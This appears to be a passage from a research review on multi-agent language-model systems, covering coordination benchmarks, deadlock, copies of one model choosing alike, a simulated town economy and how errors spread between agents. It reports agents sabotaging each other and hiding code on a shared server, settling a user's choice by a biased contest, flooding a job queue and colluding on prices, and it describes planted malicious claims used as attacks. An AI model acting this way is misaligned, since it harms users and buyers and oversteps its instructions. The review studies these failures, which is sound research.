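The failures in Silo-Bench could come from poor coordination, such as agents not asking for missing data, or from a reasoning limit that would also affect a single agent given long or scattered input. Liu and colleagues favour the coordination explanation because teams did worse than single agents with the same total input. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

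| Agents in the team | Level I, one agent | Level I, team | Level III, one agent | Level III, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The total input grows with the size of the team. From the smallest input to the largest at Level I, the single agent's success fell by 77 points and the team's by 72, so input length could account for most of the decline as teams grow. But it can't explain why a team does worse than one agent on the same input, and at Level III that difference is already 39 points with two agents.

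The exact performance losses are uncertain. The team figures in this comparison imply an average of 62% for pairs across the three levels, but the main results give 34% for the same model. Each single-agent rate also appears to come from only 30 runs, so a rate of 10% represents three successes.

Some of the variation within Level I looks more like a reasoning problem. DeepSeek teams always found the majority vote and found the largest number 93% of the time, but they calculated the standard deviation correctly only 17% of the time and the checksum 6%. In all four tasks, one agent can collect short summaries from the others. The agents had to do the arithmetic in text because they had no tool for running code, so a calculator might have prevented some of these failures.

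The evidence for a coordination failure is stronger in hidden-profile tasks. The facts are few, single agents can usually weigh them correctly, and forced disclosure nearly eliminates the errors. But this isn't true of every task with divided information. Babu and colleagues also tested agents on travel-planning tasks generated by a language model. Averaged over 12 models, agents with all the facts got 37% right without discussion, while agents with separate facts got 50% right after discussion. Lack of information can't explain the lower score. Discussion may have helped partly by giving the agents more computation.

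The two explanations also overlap, because an agent has to reason about what others don't know before it can decide what to tell them. Mythos 5 may be better at this reasoning than the other Claude models. Testing a single agent with all the facts wouldn't reveal such a difference, since it has nobody to inform.

The single agent in Silo-Bench receives its input in one piece, so the experiment controls for the input's length but not for its being scattered across messages. A better control would give one agent all the team's data as a series of separate messages, with the same repetition and the same names attached. If that agent did as badly as the team, scattered input would be enough to explain the team's failure. A second control would automatically deliver all the data to every member of the team, as forced disclosure does in HiddenBench. If the team then succeeded, the original failure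 was probably in sharing the data.

Keeping the messages fixed while giving the final agent more room to reason can also help show whether missing information caused an error. Chu and Shen did this by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries, one of which held the answer. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 with eight times the reasoning allowance. The difference is only three cases, but missing information can't have caused those errors.

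The model also got all 25 right with the original allowance when one agent first asked for the entry it needed and the other sent only that entry. Better communication can therefore prevent a reasoning failure by giving the receiving agent less to process. So a control that fixes the problem shows one way to prevent the failure, but not necessarily its only cause.

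## What happens when agents share an environment without a common plan?

In a shared environment, each agent's actions change what the others can do, whereas agents in a hidden-profile task only have to agree on an answer. Agents may need to act at the same moment or keep out of each other's way, and their instructions may conflict.

### Acting at the same moment

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested joint action with ALEM, a Minecraft-style survival game. Three agents (a forager, a miner and a warrior) gather resources, craft tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. At each step, an agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses one action, and may send its teammates a short message. An episode can last 10,000 steps.

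About a quarter of the eligible objects in the game involve teamwork. In a synchronised task, two or all three agents must act on the same object in the same step. An agent acting alone gets nothing in half of these tasks and can get a smaller reward in the other half. In a handover, one agent starts the task and another must finish it within a set number of steps. The game generates a new map and new teamwork requirements for each episode, so agents can't memorise them.

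The parameter α controls how tightly the agents depend on one another. Raising it from 0.3 (Easy) to 0.9 (Hard) shortens the handover window from 9–17 steps to 3–6 and makes synchronised tasks more likely to need all three agents. An agent doing a job outside its role succeeds with probability 1 − α, which falls from 70% to 10%. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models, but no Claude models. Each team had three copies of one model. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that teams earned on Hard.

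| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The average of about 6% is a share of the maximum score, not the success rate of joint actions. The maximum covers 93 achievements, many of them deep in the game, and no team came close to it. A scripted policy that could see the whole world scored only 11.4% on Hard. The researchers reached 22.1% in just 455 steps, but they knew the game well and played only one session at that setting.

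The models' average total was also about 6% on Easy and Medium. Tessera and colleagues think most teams coordinated too unreliably for the tighter timing to make a difference. The agents trained on the game did get worse as α rose, falling from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard.

### Separating coordination from survival

Tessera and colleagues score ordinary tasks in ALEM, such as finding food or making a pickaxe, separately from coordination tasks, because a team that does badly at ordinary tasks may not have a coordination problem. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score on ordinary tasks but did worse on coordination than Gemma 4 26B, which earned only half as much from ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4's low coordination score is therefore hard to attribute to poor survival skills.

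The researchers also ran Gemma 4 31B in four versions of the same world. It earned 12.8% of the ordinary reward playing alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% once the agents had specialised roles, and 7.3% in the full game with joint tasks. They conclude that the multi-agent structure adds difficulty beyond the basic game.

Some of the 43% drop from 12.8% to 7.3% may reflect how the agents spent their time. In another test on Hard, Gemma agents had a full guide to the game but no explanation of joint tasks. They scored 10.1% on ordinary tasks and 0.7% on coordination. With the explanation and on-screen cues, their ordinary score fell to 7.3%, but their coordination score rose to 8.8% and their total increased. The agents had probably shifted their effort to joint tasks, which the ordinary score doesn't count. The separate scores for ordinary tasks and coordination are therefore better evidence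 of a coordination problem than the 43% drop.

Agents found it especially hard to act in strict synchrony. In tasks where a lone agent gets nothing, they had to choose the same target, stand on different sides of it and act in the same step. Gemini earned 18% of the available reward on these tasks, averaged over the three difficulties, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier because the second agent had a few steps to arrive.

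In ALEM, removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score on Hard from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their ordinary scores changed much less. In CooperBench, messages barely affected success. One likely reason for the difference is that ALEM shows how many agents a nearby object needs and what they must do, so the agents mainly have to agree on who goes where and when.

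### Five agents and five forks

Agents can also fail when they compete for the same resources. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computing. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

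When agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13%, which is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.2's rate because each model was run for only 20 or 30 episodes. The GPT-5.2 agents also ate about 50% more meals per step than the random agents.

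The researchers then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87%, but with three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 episodes. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once and then have to act. With more rounds, they can see whether their plans clash and revise them before acting.

Two simple rules also eliminated deadlock, each over 20 episodes. One was to vary timing at random. The other was for even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Under the second rule, an even-numbered philosopher and the odd-numbered one on their right reach for the same fork first. Whichever one misses it must wait without a fork, so the five can't all end up holding one each.

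In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiments, both the protocol and the model affected whether agents deadlocked. The results for Gemini show that the protocol matters a great deal, and they conclude that it is the deciding factor, rather than the model's capability. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini had clearly different deadlock rates under the same protocol.

Acting one at a time in a fixed order prevented deadlock for most models, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in 60% of those episodes. Its agents often used their turns to wait, and the episodes ran out of time.

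### When copies choose alike

Anthropic argues that agents running the same model in similar contexts often make the same choice even when they have countless options. For example, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

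These are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't compare the agents with people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models with 301 people on 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

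| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

In data from November 2025, copies of the same model were much better than people at making matching choices and much worse at making different ones. Results varied widely between models. When told to differ, two copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, while two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time.

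The mathematics explains why sameness helps with one task and hurts with the other. If a model gives answer *r* with probability *p*_r, two independent copies agree with probability

agreement = Σ *p*_r²

The probability that two copies of a model independently give the same answer is 1 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1/*n* if it chooses evenly among *n* answers. An agent that names an obscure city to avoid matching its copy gains little if the copy thinks of the same city. The models often described the right strategy in their written reasoning but still chose the same answer.

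Thinking harder about the other agent may not help either. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), when several targets are equally obvious, an agent faces the same ambiguity in predicting which one a copy of itself will choose as in making its own choice. However, asking Gemini's philosophers to think about what the others would do cut deadlock to 5%. This can help if it leads some agents to hold back, but they might all hold back at once.

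Newer models can do well when they have some way to tell themselves apart. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play each game once without exchanging messages. A score of 0 matched a standard game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated play, 1 was the best joint outcome and −1 was the worst. In the game that rewarded the copies for making different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

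GPT-5.6 Luna probably didn't achieve this by choosing at random. If both copies independently choose the first of two options with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. To do better, the copies need something that distinguishes them. They played as Player 1 and Player 2, so they may have used those labels. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash, the other leading model, in larger teams.

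Using different models is one way to make agents less alike, but it can make joint action harder. In ALEM, all six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than the average of their members' same-model teams. The mean gap was 3.3 percentage points. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may communicate or plan in incompatible ways. But a synchronised task fails if any required agent fails, so a weak member could pull a mixed team below that average even if all the models communicated the same way.

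### Randomising and taking turns

If each of the 30 agents had picked a branch name at random from 10,000 options, the chance that any two matched would have been only about 4%. Adding each agent's own number to its branch name would have removed the risk.

Sharing limited capacity is harder, because agents have a reason to compete for it. In one Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

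Similarity between the agents may have made the flooding worse, but different models might have flooded the queue too, because each agent can improve its own chances by asking more often. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the queue could have accepted, so readers can't tell how much capacity the flooding wasted.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simpler version of this problem. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Suppose there are three agents and room for one. If each requests the resource with probability 1/3, the chance that two or more do so is

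3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ ≈ 26%

In Mori and Johnson's runs, teams of smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and teams of larger models in 72.5%. The researchers attribute this to agents reasoning alike from the same recent history. They warn that they didn't fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models, and most of the models were already old at the time of the study.

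The scoring rule probably contributed too. An agent gained a point if it made a request when there was room or held back when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point. Suppose three agents share a resource with room for one, and each makes a request with the same probability. Only when that probability is one half would no agent gain by changing its behavior alone, and the resource would then be overloaded in half the rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to that, so it could occur without agents reasoning alike. The larger models' rate is harder to explain this way.

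Taking turns would work better than any random rule. If the three agents requested the resource one at a time, each every third round, it would never be overloaded or idle. For the job queue, agents could submit one request each in a fixed order, or wait a random time before trying again. Only the fixed order requires agents to agree beforehand on who goes first. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate.

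### A town run by one model

If many agents have the same habits, those habits can affect a whole simulated economy. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), a preprint from September, describes a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents who work, shop and talk. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and wages. The simulation tracks every rupee, and the study covers 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

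The researchers compared runs with few tourists to runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often. With more tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items in both conditions.

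Money given directly to agents barely circulated either. In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, and about 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of it. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the money, compared with 20% to 50% in studies of human households, though the agents had little time to spend it.

Regmi and colleagues say that prices were sticky partly by design. Agents had a tool for changing prices but used it in only about 18 of some 28,000 tool calls per run. The researchers didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. They also found that the economy looked less stable the longer they watched it. The correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 and 0.75 after 26, but they had only four 12-week runs and one 26-week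 run.

It's debatable whether this was a coordination failure. An owner who never thinks about wages might behave the same way in a town with no other agents. The agents also had little chance to plan together, because about 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly due to a built-in limit on conversations.

The study gives clearer evidence that the choice of model can affect the whole economy. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, the median agent's final wealth fell by 23%, and the other outcomes they compared also changed. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six matched pairs of runs, the researchers could have missed a real effect.

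### Three agents, three languages

Agents can also have instructions that are impossible to satisfy together. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on the server) in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

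All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own code, sometimes as another agent's work. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because letting any one agent finish would have helped that agent and left the others no worse off than they would have been if the fight had continued endlessly.

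Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode was settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes were never settled.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many successful episodes, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

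In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview that ended in a truce, an agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. On a real server, it might have caused lasting damage by then. The 98% figure also applies only to three copies of Mythos 5, which may understand each other more easily than agents from different developers would.

A truce didn't necessarily give the users what they wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This ended the conflict, but the choice of language belonged to the users, so the agents should have asked them.

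Anthropic suggests that success depends on whether a model considers what other agents are thinking and whether it knows when to stop and defer to a human. The experiment didn't vary either of these separately, so this is an interpretation. Anthropic was also testing its own models in scenarios it had designed. This is more of a concern for the favourable comparison between Mythos 5 and older models than for the finding that every model sabotaged the others, which reflects badly on the company.

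### Coordinating against buyers

Agents that coordinate well can harm people outside the group. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. If four sellers offer identical goods at 14, one could cut its price to 13.99 and take all the customers, but the others could then undercut it. In the standard economic model, called Bertrand competition, the price falls until it reaches cost.

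When the agents had a private channel, they avoided this by colluding. They began almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Buyers therefore paid more than they would have under competition. Neither a single-agent baseline nor a measure of the agents' profits alone would reveal this problem.

Anthropic says the agents still colluded without a direct channel, using a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under full competition, and copies of one model might choose the same price without trying to cooperate. How far prices stayed above 10 matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report that for this version.

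Earlier research by others makes the claim more plausible. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agents, without communicating, drifted towards prices above the competitive level. When they could communicate, their prices came close to those of a cartel.

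## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

An agent that builds on another agent's message also builds on any mistake in it. An error cascade is one mistake spreading this way through several agents.

Suppose four agents are writing a report on a company, and agent A misreads last year's revenue of $14 million as $41 million. If they work in a chain, B uses the figure to calculate a growth rate, C bases a recommendation on the growth rate, and D edits the recommendation. D may never see the revenue figure, so it can't check that figure against the accounts.

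In a star, how far the error spreads depends on A's role. If A is the orchestrator, all three workers get the wrong figure with their next instructions. If A is a worker, only the orchestrator reads the figure, and it can either correct it or send it on to the others.

In a fully connected group, B, C and D all read A's message, and any of them could check the figure against the accounts and object. But if B and C repeat the figure, D sees three agents agreeing, although all three are relying on A's misreading. Imel and colleagues found that some models give a fact more weight when it is attributed to several agents, even if the extra names add no evidence.

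### Does an early error grow or die out?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim much like an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. The message graph A has a_ij = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 otherwise. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one colleague who holds it, in one round. δ is the chance that an agent who holds the claim drops it, for example after checking a source. Then

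s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that adopt it. If β = 0.1 and an agent reads three other agents that all hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, assuming the three influence it independently.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to

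s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Over several rounds, the error then changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures how much each round of message-passing multiplies exposure in the long run. In a fully connected group of four, each agent reads three others, so ρ = 3. In a two-way star, the orchestrator's claim reaches three workers in one round and comes back from all three in the next. Exposure triples every two rounds, so ρ = √3 ≈ 1.73. In a one-way chain, claims never return to the agent that sent them, so ρ = 0.

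The table applies the condition to four agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

| Layout | ρ | βρ | Compared with δ | Long-run change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 | 0.30 | Above | +10% |
| Two-way star | 1.73 | 0.17 | Below | −3% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | Below | −20% |

The agents are equally careful in all three layouts, but an early error grows only in the fully connected group. Even there, the full equation with these values predicts that the spread levels off when about 31% of agents hold the claim, because agents then drop it as fast as others adopt it.

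The condition tests whether an error will keep growing in a group that goes on exchanging messages, not whether the final answer will be wrong. A one-way chain can never meet it, however readily its agents accept mistakes. But the last agent writes the report, so a single pass down the chain can still make the report wrong. If each agent accepts the mistake with probability 0.9, the mistake survives all three handoffs with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

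### How well the model fits real runs

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running five agents for five rounds, 20 times per layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the codeword.

| Layout | β | δ | Agents infected by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
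| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically missed the observed averages by 3 to 7 percentage points. That is close, but the test was easy because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four points per layout and started every agent in the model at the average observed after the first round. Two of the infection rates, 82.3% and 98.2% before rounding, are also puzzling because 20 runs of five agents can only give whole percentages.

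The experiment also can't show whether errors die out below the threshold. A codeword has no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the fitted δ is close to zero in every layout. With δ that low, any layout in which messages can return to their sender is far above the threshold. The one-way chain is below the threshold, with βρ = 0 and δ = 0.005, but the codeword still reached 92% of its agents.

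β is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the fully connected group, so it must reflect more than how readily agents adopt a claim. An agent in the chain has only one colleague to read, so it may pay that colleague more attention. Because β varies with the layout, a developer can't estimate it in one layout and use it to predict how errors spread in another.

The fit was worse on logs of attacks, in which the researchers had planted malicious claims in the agents' messages. Averaged over six frameworks, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Two closer analyses looked at four-agent teams, both well above the threshold. In a star, βρ was 0.73 and δ was 0.08, and the false claim reached 80% of agents. In a fully connected group, βρ was 0.78 and δ was 0.10, and the false claim reached 76%.

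When the researchers turned on a filter that checks messages, βρ in the star fell to 0.12 and δ fell to zero. The condition still predicted growth, but the claim reached only 18% of agents during the run. A team that stops after a few rounds may finish before slow growth does much damage. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor, which seems right. It helps explain why extra links can make errors harder to contain, but the evidence doesn't support using it to certify a system.

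The paper doesn't appear to name the model that ran the agents, so it isn't clear which generation of models the fitted values describe.

### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in one agent's system instructions, the standing orders it receives before its task. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of six frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth, LangChain. The claim spread even though some of these teams included a reviewer.

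A plain false claim had much less effect when the researchers inserted it as an ordinary message. In nearly every combination of framework and task, it ended up in the final result in 12% of runs or fewer. The exception was MetaGPT on multi-step maths problems, at 47%. One experiment measured the share of agents and the other the share of final results, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. An honest mistake probably falls somewhere between the two, because the agent that makes it will state it confidently and build on it, but it won't have the authority of a system instruction.

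How far a claim spreads also depends on which agent it starts with. In LangGraph's star network, a claim spread to 100% of the system when it started with the supervisor and to 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, also a star, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

The spread model predicts that an early error at the hub of a four-agent star will have √3 ≈ 1.7 times the effect of one at a worker, but the observed ratios are about 10 and 6. One explanation is that workers obey their supervisor more readily than the supervisor believes them, a difference the model can't represent with a single β. Another is that the seeded worker often never used the claim, because one infected worker would be 25% of a four-agent team and both worker figures are below that. In some runs, the supervisor may not have called on that worker at all.

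In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied how many agents received an error directly. They tested six workflows that used no tools on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They gave the same false fact either to every agent that read the shared material or to only one agent.

The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-122B). The error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

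A likely reason for the difference is that agents with the correct material could contradict the one without it. This may also explain why the outdated notice spread so widely in Xie and colleagues' experiment, if the other agents had nothing to check it against. A mistake in a document that every agent reads looks more dangerous than a mistake by one agent, because the agents that review or vote start from the same false fact.

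### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method from Yu and colleagues, replaces the single β with a separate measurement of how each agent reacts. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. It does this for four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, claims that don't match their source, and irrelevant content.

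From these scores they fit two matrices for each agent *v*:

x_v^in = A_v f_v

x_v^out = M_v x_v^in

Here f_v contains the planted change and the changes in the messages that the agent reads. A_v shows how these combine into a change in the agent's input, and M_v shows how much of that change comes out in its output. (A_v belongs to one agent and is different from the message graph A.)

Suppose there is just one kind of error. A planted mistake changes B's input by 0.5, B passes on 80% of the change, and C passes on half of what it receives from B. The predicted change in C's output is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the error can reach C by a second route, REPA adds the two contributions. For the whole system, this gives

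ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L) M B z

where z is the planted change, B feeds it to the exposed agents, M contains all the agents' responses, W carries changes from one agent to the next, C selects the final output, and L is the length of the longest path. REPA treats each turn in a feedback loop as a separate step, so the sum always ends. It therefore works for a one-way chain, where the threshold is uninformative, because it adds up what arrives at the end instead of asking whether the error keeps growing.

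On HotpotQA, REPA predicted how the conditions would rank by how strongly the error affected the output. The correlation between predicted and observed rankings was 0.84, averaged over the three Qwen models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A direct regression from the planted change to the final change, which ignores the steps in between, reached 0.47. But REPA was only slightly better than the direct regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

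Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10 to test other subjects, with 1,500 questions in ten settings: seven subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three existing sets of multi-step questions. REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Its error in predicted size ranged from 0.02 for DNA to 0.49 in the worst setting. On photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82) but misjudged the sizes by 0.39 on average. A developer could use REPA to see which arrangements are most vulnerable, but not to estimate how much damage an error will do.

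The comparison with direct regression probably favors REPA. The regression uses one equation for every place an error might enter a workflow, whereas REPA uses information about which agents received the error. That information alone could improve the ranking a good deal, because shared errors did much more damage than errors given to one agent. A separate regression for each entry point would be a fairer comparison. The model that scored the changes also received information about which error had been planted, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

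In another test, the researchers disabled one agent, and a related calculation correctly identified it in 77% of cases. A method that looked only at how much each agent's own output had changed did so in 43%. The improvement makes sense because agents downstream of a fault also behave differently, and REPA subtracts the change that came from agents upstream.

Two other studies from 2026, MAS-FIRE and *Hallucination Cascade*, also plant faults. According to Yu and colleagues' comparison of methods, both examine how a system's structure affects the damage and test ways to reduce it, but neither combines measurements of single agents into a prediction for the whole system.

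### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues report, in two widely quoted figures, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because their single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be over 900%.

The two figures are "trace-level" factors. Kim and colleagues describe them as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the traces. The main text gives no formula for the estimate. They define a separate factor for wrong answers:

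task error ratio = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

| System | Trace-level factor | Failure rate | Task error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the task error ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios in the table, calculated from their published success rates, are mostly lower. By these ratios, an independent team failed on average about 18% more often than a single agent, and a team with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent.

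The averages combine tasks with very different results. On PlanCraft, independent teams failed 83% of tasks and single agents failed 43.2%, so the teams failed about 1.92 times as often. On Finance Agent, centralised teams failed 36.9% of tasks and single agents failed 65.1%, so the teams failed about 0.57 times as often.

The trace-level factor is also a strange measure of how errors spread, because it is highest for independent agents, which never read each other's messages and so can't pass errors to one another. Kim and colleagues report a coordination failure rate of 0% for these teams, which is hard to reconcile with a factor that is supposed to measure extra work from coordination failures. The factor also had no detectable effect of its own on success once their regression included the other coordination measures (p = 0.658), although its effect did seem to vary with how well a single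 agent performed.

Their counts of particular mistakes are more informative. Answers from centralised teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. Independent teams stayed within the baseline range on both measures. This is consistent with an orchestrator catching some mistakes before they reach the final answer. But an orchestrator that merges three reports would probably omit less even if it corrected nothing, so the drop in omissions may have little to do with checking.

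### Lost, late and altered messages

An error can also enter a message after a competent agent has sent it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*When Messages Go Wrong*, October 2026) studied this by fault injection, which means putting a known error into a running system to see how it responds. They used 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-like forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B.

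The researchers compared three workflows. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor instructs the worker and then checks the evidence itself. The third, which they call Flat, is the sequential workflow plus a direct link from the worker to the final agent.

In the main experiment, the researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence that the worker sent on, by dropping it, delaying it past a deadline, replacing it with an old version, altering its content, or removing part of it. Of the 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. The success rate in these runs was 53.0% for the flat setup, 3.3% for the sequential setup and 3.2% for the hierarchical setup.

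These rates are weak evidence of how often real systems fail. Five of the six faults affected the evidence handoff, and two of the workflows had no other way to pass the evidence along. Some tasks also counted as successful only if the expected evidence had arrived. In one forum task, the team gave the right answer but failed because three evidence fields were missing.

Network trouble would rarely cause the subtler faults either. In a separate test of low-level network faults, 36% had no visible effect on the agents' messages, and corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept altered content. Altered or incomplete evidence is more likely to come from the software that handles messages or from an agent that summarises badly.

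Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the workflow continued without any immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the next agent, which makes the problem obvious, but an agent that receives an incomplete message can continue without realizing anything is missing. In the revenue example, D would probably notice if C sent nothing, but not if C left out a warning that the revenue figure was provisional.

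The harm a fault does also depends on the task. With Flat, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Missing evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and in every software repair run. The repair tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision. In the shopping tasks, the purchase or other action might have succeeded before the fault occurred.

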